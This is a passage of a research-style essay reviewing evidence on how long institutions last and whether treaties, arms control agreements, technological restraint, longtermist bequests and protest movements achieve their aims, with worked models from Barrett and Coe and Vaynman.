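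Survival is a low standard, however, because an organisation can keep operating and achieve very little. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, classified international economic organisations active since 1950. She counted an organisation as alive if it met at least once a year and made some progress toward its goals, and as a zombie if it kept operating but made few meaningful advances. About 52% were alive, 38% were zombies and 10% were dead, so about two in five of the surviving organisations were making little progress toward their goals.

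The death rate Gray found is far below 39%, partly because she studied only economic organisations, and only since 1950. She also tended to count a renamed organisation as the same one. Central Asian governments, for example, renamed their economic organisation repeatedly over about twenty years without making much progress.

Gray attributes the differences mainly to staff. Organisations do better when their secretariats can attract talented people and are free to make policy. An unappealing location can put good candidates off. This is plausible, but talented people may also prefer organisations that are already doing well.

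A zombie organisation can sometimes recover or take on a new purpose. The Economic Community of West African States was founded in 1975 to free trade among its members, but did little to achieve this. In 1990 it turned to security and intervened in Liberia's civil war, and it later built what many regarded as Africa's most effective peacekeeping system. *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality* (Gray 2026), a guide for policymakers, argues that stagnation need not mean failure, because continued meetings preserve legal authority and working relationships that governments may need later. That is a reason to keep a dormant organisation, but it is little help to a plan that needs the organisation to act now.

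### Whether institutions should last

Thomas Jefferson argued in letters to James Madison that the dead should not govern the living, as Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton recount in their *Introduction* (2012). He proposed that every constitution expire after 19 years. He had calculated from mortality tables that most of the adults alive at any given time would be dead by then, so most adults would be living under rules they had had no chance to approve.

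Jefferson's figure matches the observed half-life only by coincidence. He wanted each generation to choose its own rules in an orderly way, whereas many constitutions have ended because of coups and wars. The average lifespan therefore shows how fragile constitutions are, but not what would happen if countries replaced them on a schedule.

Elkins and colleagues generally favor long-lasting constitutions. They argue that citizens need time to learn what a constitution requires before they can defend it, and that parties, courts and central banks also develop better under stable rules. Long-lived constitutions tend to accompany wealth and democracy, but rich democracies may have less reason to replace their constitutions. France has remained democratic through several changes of constitution. The book's *Conclusion* also mentions some evidence that periodic replacement has benefits.

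Jefferson's objection is strongest against rules that later generations can't change. It mostly doesn't apply to Norway's constitution, because Norwegians have kept rewriting the parts they no longer wanted. But the power to amend a constitution also weakens any promise its founders hoped to make binding.

Planned expiry of the kind Jefferson wanted is very rare among international organisations. Of the 218 that ended, only four did so because their founding treaty ran out. One was the European Coal and Steel Community, which six governments created in the early 1950s under a fifty-year treaty. The treaty expired on schedule in 2002, after the wider European institutions had taken over the Community's work, but the Community still counts among the 218.

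## Treaties and attempts to hold back weapons and technologies

How long an institution lasts is weak evidence of whether it changed what governments did. Researchers have tried to measure how treaties changed government behavior, usually by comparing countries that joined with countries that did not, or the same countries before and after joining. Their results are closer to estimates of causal effect than most of the evidence on megaprojects and national plans.

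In 2022 Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues combined these studies in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* and concluded, in the title of their article, that "international treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects".

### What 224 studies found

Hoffman wrote for Democracy Without Borders that the team reviewed 24,096 records and found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effects. Poirier explained in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that only 82 of those studies gave enough detail to combine, and that the final analysis covered 53 treaties.

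The studies measured outcomes as different as child labor, torture and carbon emissions, so the team needed a common scale. Hoffman, Hughsam and colleagues (2016), in *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, the plan for the review, proposed dividing each difference in average outcomes by the standard deviation, which measures how much the outcome varies. On that scale 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. The final study used Z-statistics instead:

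Z = estimated effect / standard error

The standard error measures how far an estimate is likely to be off by chance, and chance alone rarely produces a Z beyond 2 in either direction. But Z depends on both the size of an effect and the amount of data. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of observations, so an effect that gives a Z of 1 with 100 observations gives a Z of 2 with 400. Studies of trade often use very large datasets, which may have made trade treaties look better by comparison.

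Poirier and Hoffman compare six kinds of treaty in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had the effects their members intended. Those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security had no measurable effect on average. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, including an association with more child labor, while the main postwar trade agreement, the GATT, was associated with less child labor.

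Trade treaties probably worked better because trading partners can retaliate. If one country raises tariffs in breach of a treaty, others can raise theirs, but no government would respond to torture abroad by torturing its own citizens. This would also explain why trade treaties worked with or without formal enforcement. For the other five kinds, the only design feature that seemed to help was enforcement, meaning that some authority could impose a penalty such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference.

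The team averaged estimated effects within each field and did not count how many of the 53 treaties worked, so these findings do not give a success rate. The average can be near zero even if a few treaties were very effective. It can also be near zero because researchers have not studied a field well enough to detect an effect, which Poirier and Hoffman concede for some of these treaties.

### Which treaties researchers study, and who signs them

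The 53 treaties are a tiny fraction of the more than 250,000 that exist. The review covered only treaties among more than two countries, so it leaves out the US-Soviet nuclear treaties and isn't direct evidence about a US-China deal on AI. Treaties negotiated by smaller groups did better, especially groups of fewer than about five countries, but nobody tested whether this pattern extends to two countries. The review also omits treaties that negotiators never finished, such as the proposed global treaty on plastics. Talks on that treaty collapsed for the second time in August 2025, according to Utrecht University's *Global environmental treaties are paralysed*.

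Nobody can assign countries to treaties at random, and those that join may differ from those that stay out, including in their economies. *Insights from international environmental legislation and protocols for the global plastic treaty* cites a study of 22 environmental treaties in which dependence on a narrow range of exports explained 60% of countries' tendency to sign.

Political scientists have argued over how much this distorts the results. In 2000 Beth Simmons found that governments that accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting certain payments mostly kept to it. Jana von Stein objected in 2005 that the rule mainly screened out governments that were unlikely to comply. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) that a treaty can both screen governments and constrain them. After matching similar countries,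 they still found effects close to Simmons's original ones. They were debating a finance treaty, the kind that did best in the 2022 review. If the governments that join such treaties are already willing to comply, the review may credit the treaties with some compliance that would have happened without them.

With human rights treaties, selection can work in the other direction. Hollyer and Rosendorff (2010), in *Do Human Rights Agreements Prolong the Tenure of Autocratic Ratifiers?*, reported that the worst offenders joined more often, and that joining had little effect on abuse in autocracies. Yonatan Lupu estimated governments' underlying preferences with a method designed for members of the US Congress. According to Washington Monthly, he concluded that differences in who signs probably explain why signatories have worse records. Christopher Fariss pointed out that human rights monitors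 have become stricter over time, so a country can get a worse rating without behaving worse. When he corrected for this, joining a treaty was associated with better treatment of citizens. The harmful effects reported in the review are therefore doubtful, as is the idea that these treaties do nothing.

The result on enforcement has a similar weakness, because governments may accept penalties only in treaties they already intend to obey. Poirier and Hoffman also found the largest effects right after signing, before a treaty had legal force. They suggested that negotiation itself changes governments' behavior, but governments may sign when they have already decided to change.

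### Montreal, Kyoto and Paris

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is perhaps the most successful treaty of any kind, even though environmental treaties had no measurable effect on average. Governments first agreed to cut production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants and spray propellants that were destroying the ozone layer. They later agreed to phase them out completely, and countries have now eliminated about 98% of ozone-depleting substances. A UN-backed scientific panel expects the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040 and over Antarctica by about 2066.

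The economist Scott Barrett explained the contrast with climate treaties in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003). No world government can force a country to join a treaty or stay in it, so a treaty has to be *self-enforcing*, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Suppose there are *N* identical countries. Cutting pollution costs a country *c* and brings a benefit *b* to every country, itself included. If *b* is less than *c*, no country will cut alone, and the number of members in a self-enforcing treaty is

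k = c/b, rounded up to a whole number

If each of 100 countries can cut pollution at a cost of 10 to itself and a benefit of 3 to every country, including itself, only four join the treaty. Each gets 4 × 3 − 10 = 2. If one left, the other three would stop cutting pollution because they would lose by continuing, and the country that left would lose its gain of 2. A fifth country would get 5 × 3 − 10 = 5 by joining but 12 by staying out, so it stays out. If all 100 cut pollution, each would gain 290.

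Raising the cost to 299 makes all 100 countries join, because the treaty now collapses if any country leaves, but each country gains only 1. In this model, nearly every country joins a treaty only when there is little to gain from it.

The Montreal Protocol escaped this trap partly because CFCs were an unusual problem. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that phasing them out would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it about $1.4 trillion in benefits even if no other country acted, so *b* was already much larger than *c* for the United States. Countries with less to gain had other reasons to join. Members banned trade in CFCs with non-members, which made staying out more costly as membership grew. From 1991, a fund also paid poorer countries' extra costs. Barrett gave the trade ban much of the credit. Members hardly ever had to use it because almost every country joined.

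The climate treaties had no comparable incentives.

| | Montreal (1987) | Kyoto (1997) | Paris (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must cut | All members, poorer ones later | Industrial countries | Each country sets its own target |
| Cost of staying out | Lost trade | None | None |
| Penalty for missing a target | Possible loss of treaty rights, including trade | A bigger cut in the next round | None |

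A country could avoid the Kyoto Protocol's penalty for missing its target by refusing to take part in the next round. The United States signed but never ratified the treaty, and Canada withdrew when it was far off its target. All 36 countries that took full part in the first round, from 2008 to 2012, met their targets, nine of them by buying emission credits. Several eastern European members had met theirs before they signed, because their industries had collapsed along with communism. World carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels still rose to about one and a half times their 1990 level.

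Kyoto's members therefore all complied, but the treaty had little effect. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom warned in 1996 that high compliance often means a treaty requires little more than its members would have done anyway. Kyoto did change some behavior. Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr estimated that its targets cut members' domestic emissions by about 7%, but that emissions from producing their imports offset the reduction. Montreal's trade ban was meant to prevent that kind of shift to imports.

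The Paris Agreement attracted nearly every country by letting each choose its own targets, although the United States has left twice. UN projections of warming this century have fallen from 3–3.5°C at the time of the agreement to 2.8°C under the policies in place in 2025, which is still far above the goal of well below 2°C. Cheap solar panels and batteries explain some of that fall, and nobody can say with confidence how much the agreement contributed.

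Critics of Barrett's emphasis on design can point out that chemical companies soon had substitutes for CFCs, whereas fossil fuels supplied most of the world's energy. The United States had already banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, nine years before the treaty. A weaker treaty might also have worked well on a problem this cheap to solve. The trade ban probably mattered most for persuading the last countries to join, and a similar ban on everything made with fossil fuels would have been much harder to impose.

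### Why rivals rarely limit their arms

Members of the Montreal Protocol can check on one another by sampling the air, whereas weapons are usually harder to monitor from outside. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the government cracked down.

Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, sorted 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 into four levels of oversight. They did this during a two-day workshop, using a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. At the highest level, an independent body can check what countries report. At the two levels below that, countries report on themselves or can only raise concerns with one another. The largest group, nearly 40% of the agreements, has no oversight.

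Wan and colleagues also found that governments made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. Inspections under older agreements continued. They describe agreements without enforcement as especially fragile, but they did not test whether verified ones last longer. Two of the most closely verified treaties, on intermediate-range and long-range nuclear missiles, have ended, while the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections, remains in force.

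The number of arms control agreements, like the number of sanctions, depends on the definition. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* counts about 225 since 1713, including terms that victors imposed on the defeated, such as the Treaty of Versailles. Even by this broad count, arms control agreements have been only slightly more common than wars between states.

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that arms control deals are rare partly because inspectors learn things that would help an enemy, such as where a base is vulnerable. They considered the usual explanation, that governments fear secret cheating, incomplete because a country could prove its compliance by letting inspectors in. A workable deal has to reveal enough to expose cheating but not so much that it endangers the inspected country.

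In their model, one country might arm in secret while another watches. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, the first country keeps its promise if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the value the deal creates, which the cheater would lose if exposed. *G* is what the cheater gains from having the new weapons, and *k* is the cost of trying. Suppose λ is 0.2, *G* is 30 and *k* is 1, so cheating is worth 5. If *S* is 10 and τ is only 0.2, the expected loss is 0.36 × 10, or 3.6, and the country cheats. Inspections that raise τ to 0.6 increase the expected loss to 6.8, which is enough to deter it.

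But inspections may also make an attack more attractive to the rival, which will then demand more to stay in the deal. If that leaves only 6 of the 10 to reward the inspected country, the expected loss from cheating drops to about 4.1, and the deal fails again. When inspections reveal too much, no level of monitoring satisfies both sides.

Coe and Vaynman found this pattern in three arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed inspectors even though it no longer had much to hide, because it believed the United States would use what they learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France refused to rely on limits it could not check. In 1922 the naval powers did agree to limit battleships, which spies could count in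 shipyards, and they kept the limits until Japan's withdrawal took effect at the end of 1936. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own.

Other researchers put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman answer that opponents of a treaty can block it largely because neither side will accept inspections strict enough to reassure them. In her later book, Vaynman argues that political upheaval can make a deal easier because a government that was sure its rival would cheat becomes less sure. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their treaty on intermediate-range missiles in December 1987, while American officials were still debating whether Mikhail Gorbachev meant to cooperate. They destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under it. The treaty had no end date, but the United States left in 2019, citing Russian violations, and Russia announced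 in 2025 that it would no longer abide by the limits, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes.

Countries sometimes sign treaties but do not ratify them. Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues (2026) studied these cases in *Signed but Not Sealed*, using the same Uppsala database. They found no link between lower ratification and stricter verification or any other design feature they tested. They suspected domestic politics, especially in the United States, where treaties need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The Senate rejected a ban on nuclear tests in 1999. The evidence for this explanation comes from individual cases, since the database does not measure domestic politics.

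### Five attempts to control nuclear and biological weapons

Whether an arms treaty worked depends partly on what its makers wanted. John Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes the goals of disarmament, stability and advantage over a rival, and argues that governments often pursue several at once. The cases below are famous, so they can show how such efforts succeed or fail but not how often.

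In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations for an international authority to control uranium and all dangerous nuclear work. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was running. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first and refused to give up its veto over punishments. The Security Council never approved the plan, and the Soviets tested a bomb in August 1949.

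*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews several explanations for the failure of the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy. Zaidi and Dafoe blamed growing Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, secrecy and domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues concluded that the Soviets saw the plan as a way to make American dominance permanent. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, so it is unclear whether he would have accepted any version of the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe still considered the period a rare opportunity, because leaders seriously discussed proposals that would normally have seemed naive.

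Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, five countries kept their nuclear weapons and promised to work toward disarmament, while the others promised not to acquire any. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that a president in the 1970s might face 15 to 25 nuclear-armed countries. Today there are nine. About 190 countries have joined the treaty, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991.

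The treaty very likely helped keep the number of nuclear-armed countries at nine, below Kennedy's forecast, because it made inspections routine and gave governments some assurance about their neighbors. But nobody knows how many countries it stopped. Forecasters were overestimating the spread of the bomb before the treaty existed, probably because they assumed that countries able to build one would do so. Kennedy had also said in 1960 that 10 to 20 countries would have a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964, and only five had tested a bomb by then. American security guarantees and pressure on allies also discouraged several countries.

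Iraq, Libya and Syria all ran secret nuclear programs while they were members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, although the UN does not recognize the withdrawal as legitimate (Finke 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*). The record on disarmament is mixed. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000, but China is expanding its arsenal and now has around 620, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates reported by Defence Industry Europe.

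The Biological Weapons Convention was the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons. Governments signed it in 1972, and it took effect in 1975. President Nixon had already ended the American program unilaterally in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then greatly expanded its own program, which employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. When anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. A scientist who defected in 1989 revealed the scale of the program, and President Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

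The convention succeeded by the measure of delivery, and it has lasted more than fifty years. But one of its main sponsors broke it from the start, and other governments had no proof of this for well over a decade. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement on verification, partly because it feared inspections would expose commercial and defense secrets. This concern is close to the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe.

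The ban on chemical weapons, in force since 1997, has inspectors. In 2023 they confirmed that members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, eleven years after the final deadline. Syria used chemical weapons after joining. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) says inspections were crucial to the effectiveness of this treaty and of START. The 2022 review found no benefit from oversight in general, but it left out treaties between two countries, such as START, and self-reporting may do little even where inspections help.

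START, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, is the clearest success among the nuclear agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in July 1991, five months before the Soviet Union broke up. It limited each side to 6,000 long-range warheads, counted by agreed rules, and both sides met the limits on time in December 2001. New START, signed in 2010, lowered the limit to 1,550 deployed warheads, and both sides met that too. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, after invading Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026 with no successor. The end of the Cold War would have led to large cuts anyway, but the treaties let each side verify the other's reductions.

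The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 also worked while its members kept to it. Iran gave up most of its enriched uranium and accepted inspections, and other governments lifted sanctions. President Obama made it a political agreement rather than a treaty, which avoided a Senate vote he would probably have lost but made the deal easy for his successor to abandon. President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly found Iran in compliance. Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019 and by 2021 was enriching uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade. The United States and Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025 and attacked the country again in February 2026.

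A survival analysis that counts the endings of both START and the Iran deal as failures would be misleading, because START ran for the fifteen years its makers had agreed on, while the Iran deal collapsed well before its main limits were due to expire. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, made a similar objection to research that inferred governments' commitment from how long their agreements lasted. Treaties also don't usually define when their work is finished. Finke examined the terms of several arms control and environmental agreements, including START and the Montreal Protocol, and found none with criteria for ending the whole treaty because it had met its goal. They mainly set out how a dissatisfied member can leave.

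### Restraint without a treaty

Nixon's decision on biological weapons shows that governments sometimes hold back without any promise from a rival. AI Impacts looked for such cases in a project on "resisted technological temptations", meaning available, valuable technologies that people chose not to pursue. Its case studies include nuclear power, geoengineering and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers.

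In 2020 tens of thousands of people offered to be deliberately infected in trials of Covid vaccines, which might have produced results faster. Researchers did not infect the first volunteers until 2021, after regulators had approved several vaccines. Geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, for example with particles in the upper atmosphere. Harvard researchers planned to fly a balloon over Sweden in 2021 to test equipment, without releasing any particles, but called off the flight after environmental groups and the indigenous Saami objected. They gave up the project in 2024.

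Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, argued in *Let's Think about Slowing Down AI* (2022) that many countries had held back from potentially useful technologies without coordinating. Her examples included human cloning and the genetic modification of people. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, and nobody is known to have cloned a person since. Governments tried to negotiate a treaty against human cloning but settled in 2005 for a declaration with no legal force. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited, and a court later sent him to prison.

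Scientists have also restrained their own research. In 1974 leading biologists called for a pause on certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Their colleagues largely observed it until a 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, replaced it with safety rules. Governments relaxed the rules within a few years when the feared accidents did not occur.

Leo Szilard's attempt to keep nuclear research out of scientific journals was less successful. In 1939 he asked physicists not to publish results that could help Germany build a bomb, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway. American physicists began withholding papers the following year. Hatz reports that Grace judged the effort a limited or ambiguous success that probably helped later censorship develop. Soviet spies still penetrated the wartime bomb project despite its secrecy. A single group could defeat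 Szilard's first attempt because it relied on voluntary cooperation, unlike Italy's decision to close its nuclear plants after a 1987 referendum, which no other country could undo.

The main objection to this research is that AI Impacts chose its cases because they ended in restraint. Twenty such cases would imply a success rate of 50% if people had seriously tried to stop forty technologies, but 2% if they had tried to stop a thousand. The list is still useful against the claim that people always develop whatever is possible and profitable, which a few good counterexamples can refute.

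It is also debatable whether some of these cases belong on the list. Nuclear plants have on average cost more than twice their budgets, which was enough to deter many investors, and it isn't obvious who would have paid for a cloned child. But opposition may have caused part of the cost, at least in nuclear power, where stricter rules lengthened construction. We also don't yet know how long the restraint will last in the cases that continue. For example, at least one American company has been releasing small amounts of sunlight-reflecting particles from balloons since 2022, although governments haven't agreed on whether anyone should.

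## Movements, foundations and bequests aimed at later generations

Private groups have also tried to shape the distant future, usually with less money than governments and no legal power to compel cooperation. People began to dispute how well these groups had done after the philosopher William MacAskill published *What We Owe the Future* (2022), a popular defense of longtermism. Some skeptics in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do the most good they can with limited resources, agreed that future people matter. But they argued that movements aimed at the far future have a dismal record, and that the people who did most for later generations were mainly trying to help their contemporaries or their own children.

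### The dispute over longtermism's record

The skeptics' first case is Benjamin Franklin, who left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia when he died in 1790. The cities were to lend the money to young tradesmen at 5% interest, spend part of the fund after a century, and let the rest grow for another hundred years. At that rate, each gift would grow to about £131,000 in the first century. After two centuries, Boston had about $5 million and Philadelphia about $2 million. Most of the money went to a private college. Skeptics call the bequest a failure because it was trivial compared with Franklin's other achievements, such as his diplomacy in France.

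That seems too harsh. The cities kept the funds going for 200 years. If such funds had the 19-year half-life estimated for constitutions, fewer than one in a thousand would last that long. The bequest also cost Franklin little, so it should be compared with other uses of £2,000, not with his whole career. A better criticism is that two identical gifts had such different outcomes, which suggests that the result depended heavily on later managers and on luck.

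Perpetual foundations limit their annual giving so that their endowments never run out. The Ford and Rockefeller foundations helped pay for the Green Revolution, which greatly increased harvests in poor countries, but both were still fairly young at the time. The Ford Foundation later moved to the political left, and Henry Ford II, the founder's grandson, resigned from its board in 1976. Many large donors now prefer to spend everything within a set period. In 2025 Bill Gates announced that the Gates Foundation would close by 2045.

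Robert Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on how to do good, replied that supporters of perpetual foundations already expect at least 90% of them, and perhaps 99%, to achieve next to nothing. They hope that a few large wins will pay for the failures, as with business startups. Suppose a foundation earns a return of *r* a year after inflation and runs a risk *q* each year of losing everything. After *t* years, its average size as a multiple of the original gift is

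[(1 − q)(1 + r)]^t

If foundations earn 5% a year and each has a 2% yearly risk of failing, only about 1.8% survive 200 years, but each survivor's money has grown about 17,000-fold. Averaged over all the foundations, including those that failed, the money has grown about 300-fold.

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the managers of a surviving foundation still want what the founder wanted. Someone could also use the same reasoning to excuse any number of failures. Startup investors can name companies whose returns covered their losses on the rest, and one critic pointed out that perpetual foundations have no comparable success. But if one foundation in a hundred succeeds, there is an 82% chance that the first 20 will all fail. It would take about 300 failures in a row to cast serious doubt on the 1% figure, and nobody in the dispute had a list nearly that long.

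Communist revolutions are the skeptics' most disturbing example. Revolutionaries imposed terrible suffering to create a classless society that never came about, and some estimates put the deaths at nearly 100 million. When a plan's harms are certain and come first, its planners must predict its benefits very accurately for it to do more good than harm.

This lesson holds whether or not communism was a form of longtermism, which is doubtful. Marx had a theory of where history was heading, but most revolutionaries expected benefits within a generation or two. So did the people who fought slavery or campaigned for wider voting rights, and they often succeeded. Anyone who counts communism as longtermist should probably count those movements too.

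The skeptics concede that religions are the exception, since several have shaped billions of lives over many centuries. However, these are the survivors among a great many faiths and sects, most of which left little trace. Moreover, many believers cared about an afterlife or expected the world to end soon, and had no plan for its distant future.

Others offered counterexamples. Lincoln reportedly said that abolishing slavery by constitutional amendment would settle the fate of "unborn millions to come". The preamble to the US Constitution mentions "our posterity", and President Kennedy appealed to the rights of future generations in arguing for limits on nuclear testing. The skeptics replied that they meant only efforts made chiefly for the far future, and that these people also had pressing reasons to act for their own generation.

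Both sides' conclusions therefore depend on which efforts they count. Few efforts were aimed chiefly at the far future, and most of those look disappointing. Including every effort whose planners mentioned posterity adds many successes, but almost any reform would then qualify. Wiblin added that people aiming at the near term produced nearly all of the world's progress because they made nearly all of the effort. If 99.9% of effort went to near-term goals and produced 99% of the progress, long-term effort would still have been about ten times as productive per unit. Those percentages are guesses, so they show only that long-term efforts could have had a high return despite producing a small share of past progress.

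The most serious objection, from someone who had offered several of the counterexamples, was that neither side had looked for a representative sample, so neither could infer a base rate. This undermines both the claim that the record is dismal and the claim that it is good. The skeptics' argument that longtermists should pay attention to past failures still holds, but the failure rate is unknown.

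### How often protest groups win

Sociologists have more systematic evidence about groups that seek social change, though most of these groups wanted results within their members' lifetimes. In *The Strategy of Social Protest*, William Gamson studied 53 American groups that challenged some part of the established order between 1800 and 1945. He aimed for a representative sample instead of choosing famous cases. For each group he asked whether its opponents came to accept it as legitimate, and whether the people it hoped to help gained new advantages. Harris (2019), in *How Tractable is Changing the Course of History?*, gives the results:

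| | New advantages | No new advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by opponents | 20 groups (38%) | 5 groups (9%) |
| Not accepted | 6 groups (11%) | 22 groups (42%) |

Of the 53 groups, 26 (49%) won new advantages. With the uniform prior described earlier, the 95% interval is about 36% to 62%. But Gamson could study only groups that had left enough of a record, and Harris notes that including more small, obscure groups would probably lower the rate.

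Gamson found that groups with a single demand did better than those with several, and that centralized groups without internal factions did better than loose or divided ones. Groups that used violence or disruption also won more often. Giugni (1998) reports in *Was It Worth the Effort?* that most researchers who reanalysed Gamson's data agreed with him at least in part. Steedly and Foley (1979) found in *The success of protest groups* that groups threatening to replace or destroy established ones usually failed, that groups with many strong allies tended to do better, and that violence did little to predict the outcome. Jack Goldstone raised more serious doubts about Gamson's findings and put more weight on the political conditions that groups faced.

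Later reviews of published research arrived at very different success rates:

- Paul Burstein and April Linton found that 31% of interest groups and movement organisations had a statistically significant and substantial effect on policy.
- Katrin Uba found a direct effect in about 52% of 244 cases, with another 21% having an effect that depended on other conditions.
- Edwin Amenta and colleagues found at least one positive effect for 50 of 54 movements, or 93%.

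The last review's standard for success is easy to meet, because a movement that influenced one outcome and failed on all the others would pass. In 47 of the 50 successful cases, the movement's influence depended on something else, such as sympathetic politicians. Harris concluded from this and other comparative research that movements rarely change policy without public support or political allies.

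Proving that a movement caused a change is hard, even in dramatic cases. Giugni describes protests in Leipzig, East Germany, that grew from at most 200 people in January 1989 to hundreds of thousands by the end of the year. The communist government fell, but Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms had already weakened the Soviet bloc, and they also encouraged people to join the protests.

Researchers have sometimes used the weather to isolate the effect of a protest, since rain keeps people at home for reasons unrelated to politics. One such study of the conservative Tea Party movement linked an extra 0.1% of the population protesting to a rise of 1.9 percentage points in the Republican share of the vote. Social Change Lab, a nonprofit that studies protest, has reviewed research of this kind and reports shifts of a few percentage points in votes and public opinion. Shifts of that size can decide a close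 election but fall well short of what most movements want.

### Campaigns to overthrow governments

Erica Chenoweth, a political scientist at Harvard, doubted that nonviolent resistance worked and set out to test it with Maria Stephan. According to Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025), they collected data on 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006, each with at least 1,000 participants. They counted a campaign as a success only if it reached its goal within a year of its peak. They left out the American civil rights movement, which did not try to overthrow the government, and counted India's independence movement as only a partial success because the British took too long to leave.

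Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, extended the count to 628 campaigns that sought to remove a national leader or win territorial independence. By the end of 2019, 565 of them had finished:

| Outcome | Nonviolent campaigns | Violent campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 51% | 26% |
| Limited success | 16% | 12% |
| Failure | 33% | 61% |

These averages cover periods with very different success rates. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 65% of the time in the 1990s but less than 34% of the time after 2010. A forecast based on the 1990s rate would have predicted nearly twice as many successes after 2010 as there were. Violent campaigns succeeded only 8% of the time after 2010.

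Chenoweth's research group, the Nonviolent Action Lab, reports an even worse record for mass movements demanding democracy since 2010, with about 90% defeated. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 34%, which comes from a larger count that also includes campaigns with other aims, such as independence.

In 2020 Chenoweth mainly blamed changes in the campaigns. The average campaign drew 2.7% of the population at its peak in the 1990s but only 1.3% after 2010. Organisers also relied too much on street demonstrations and neglected strikes and other noncooperation, which disrupt a government more. By 2025, Harvard Magazine reports, Chenoweth was also emphasizing what governments had learned. Autocrats had trained their security forces to stay loyal, removed officers they distrusted, and begun helping one another.

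The second explanation might also account for the failure of armed campaigns, which does not depend on how people organise peaceful protests. But rebels had other problems too, such as losing American and Soviet sponsors after the Cold War. If governments did learn from earlier defeats, past success rates are a poor guide to any contest in which opponents can study the record and adapt.

Race Maksimovic and Raqib (2026) object in *Does Nonviolent Action Still Work?* that judging one round of protest by whether a leader falls obscures real gains. The earlier data give this some support. Nonviolent campaigns were ten times as likely as violent ones to produce a democracy within five years, even if they did not remove the government at first. But this comparison is with armed revolts, so it doesn't show what would have happened without any campaign.

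### Can small groups steer history?

A group can affect history without moving it in the intended direction. Harris examined how far a small group of thoughtful people, such as one advocacy organisation, can deliberately change the course of events. Harris did this work for Sentience Institute, a nonprofit that wants people to give more moral consideration to animals and other sentient beings. It compared historians' explanations of the Industrial Revolution, the First World War, the French Revolution and the rise of American environmentalism in the 1960s, and reviewed the research on movements.

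The conclusion was that small groups can significantly influence history, although chance and slow-moving forces such as economic growth limit what they can do. The role of chance varied considerably between cases. War in 1914 may well have depended on a few events, including the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand. Some kind of upheaval in France seemed likely anyway, but its course depended more on chance. The Industrial Revolution probably didn't depend much on chance.

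The study changed the views of Harris and its editor, Jacy Reese Anthis, only modestly and in different directions. Harris came to see a larger role for luck, which makes history harder to steer, but did not significantly change an already high estimate of the importance of long-term forces. Anthis became slightly more optimistic. He had expected more agreement among historians that the major events were inevitable, and lower success rates for social movements.

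Harris relied on summaries of historical debates that are mostly unsettled, so only small changes of view seem appropriate. The positive conclusion also calls for some caution because the institute's own strategy depends on small groups having influence.

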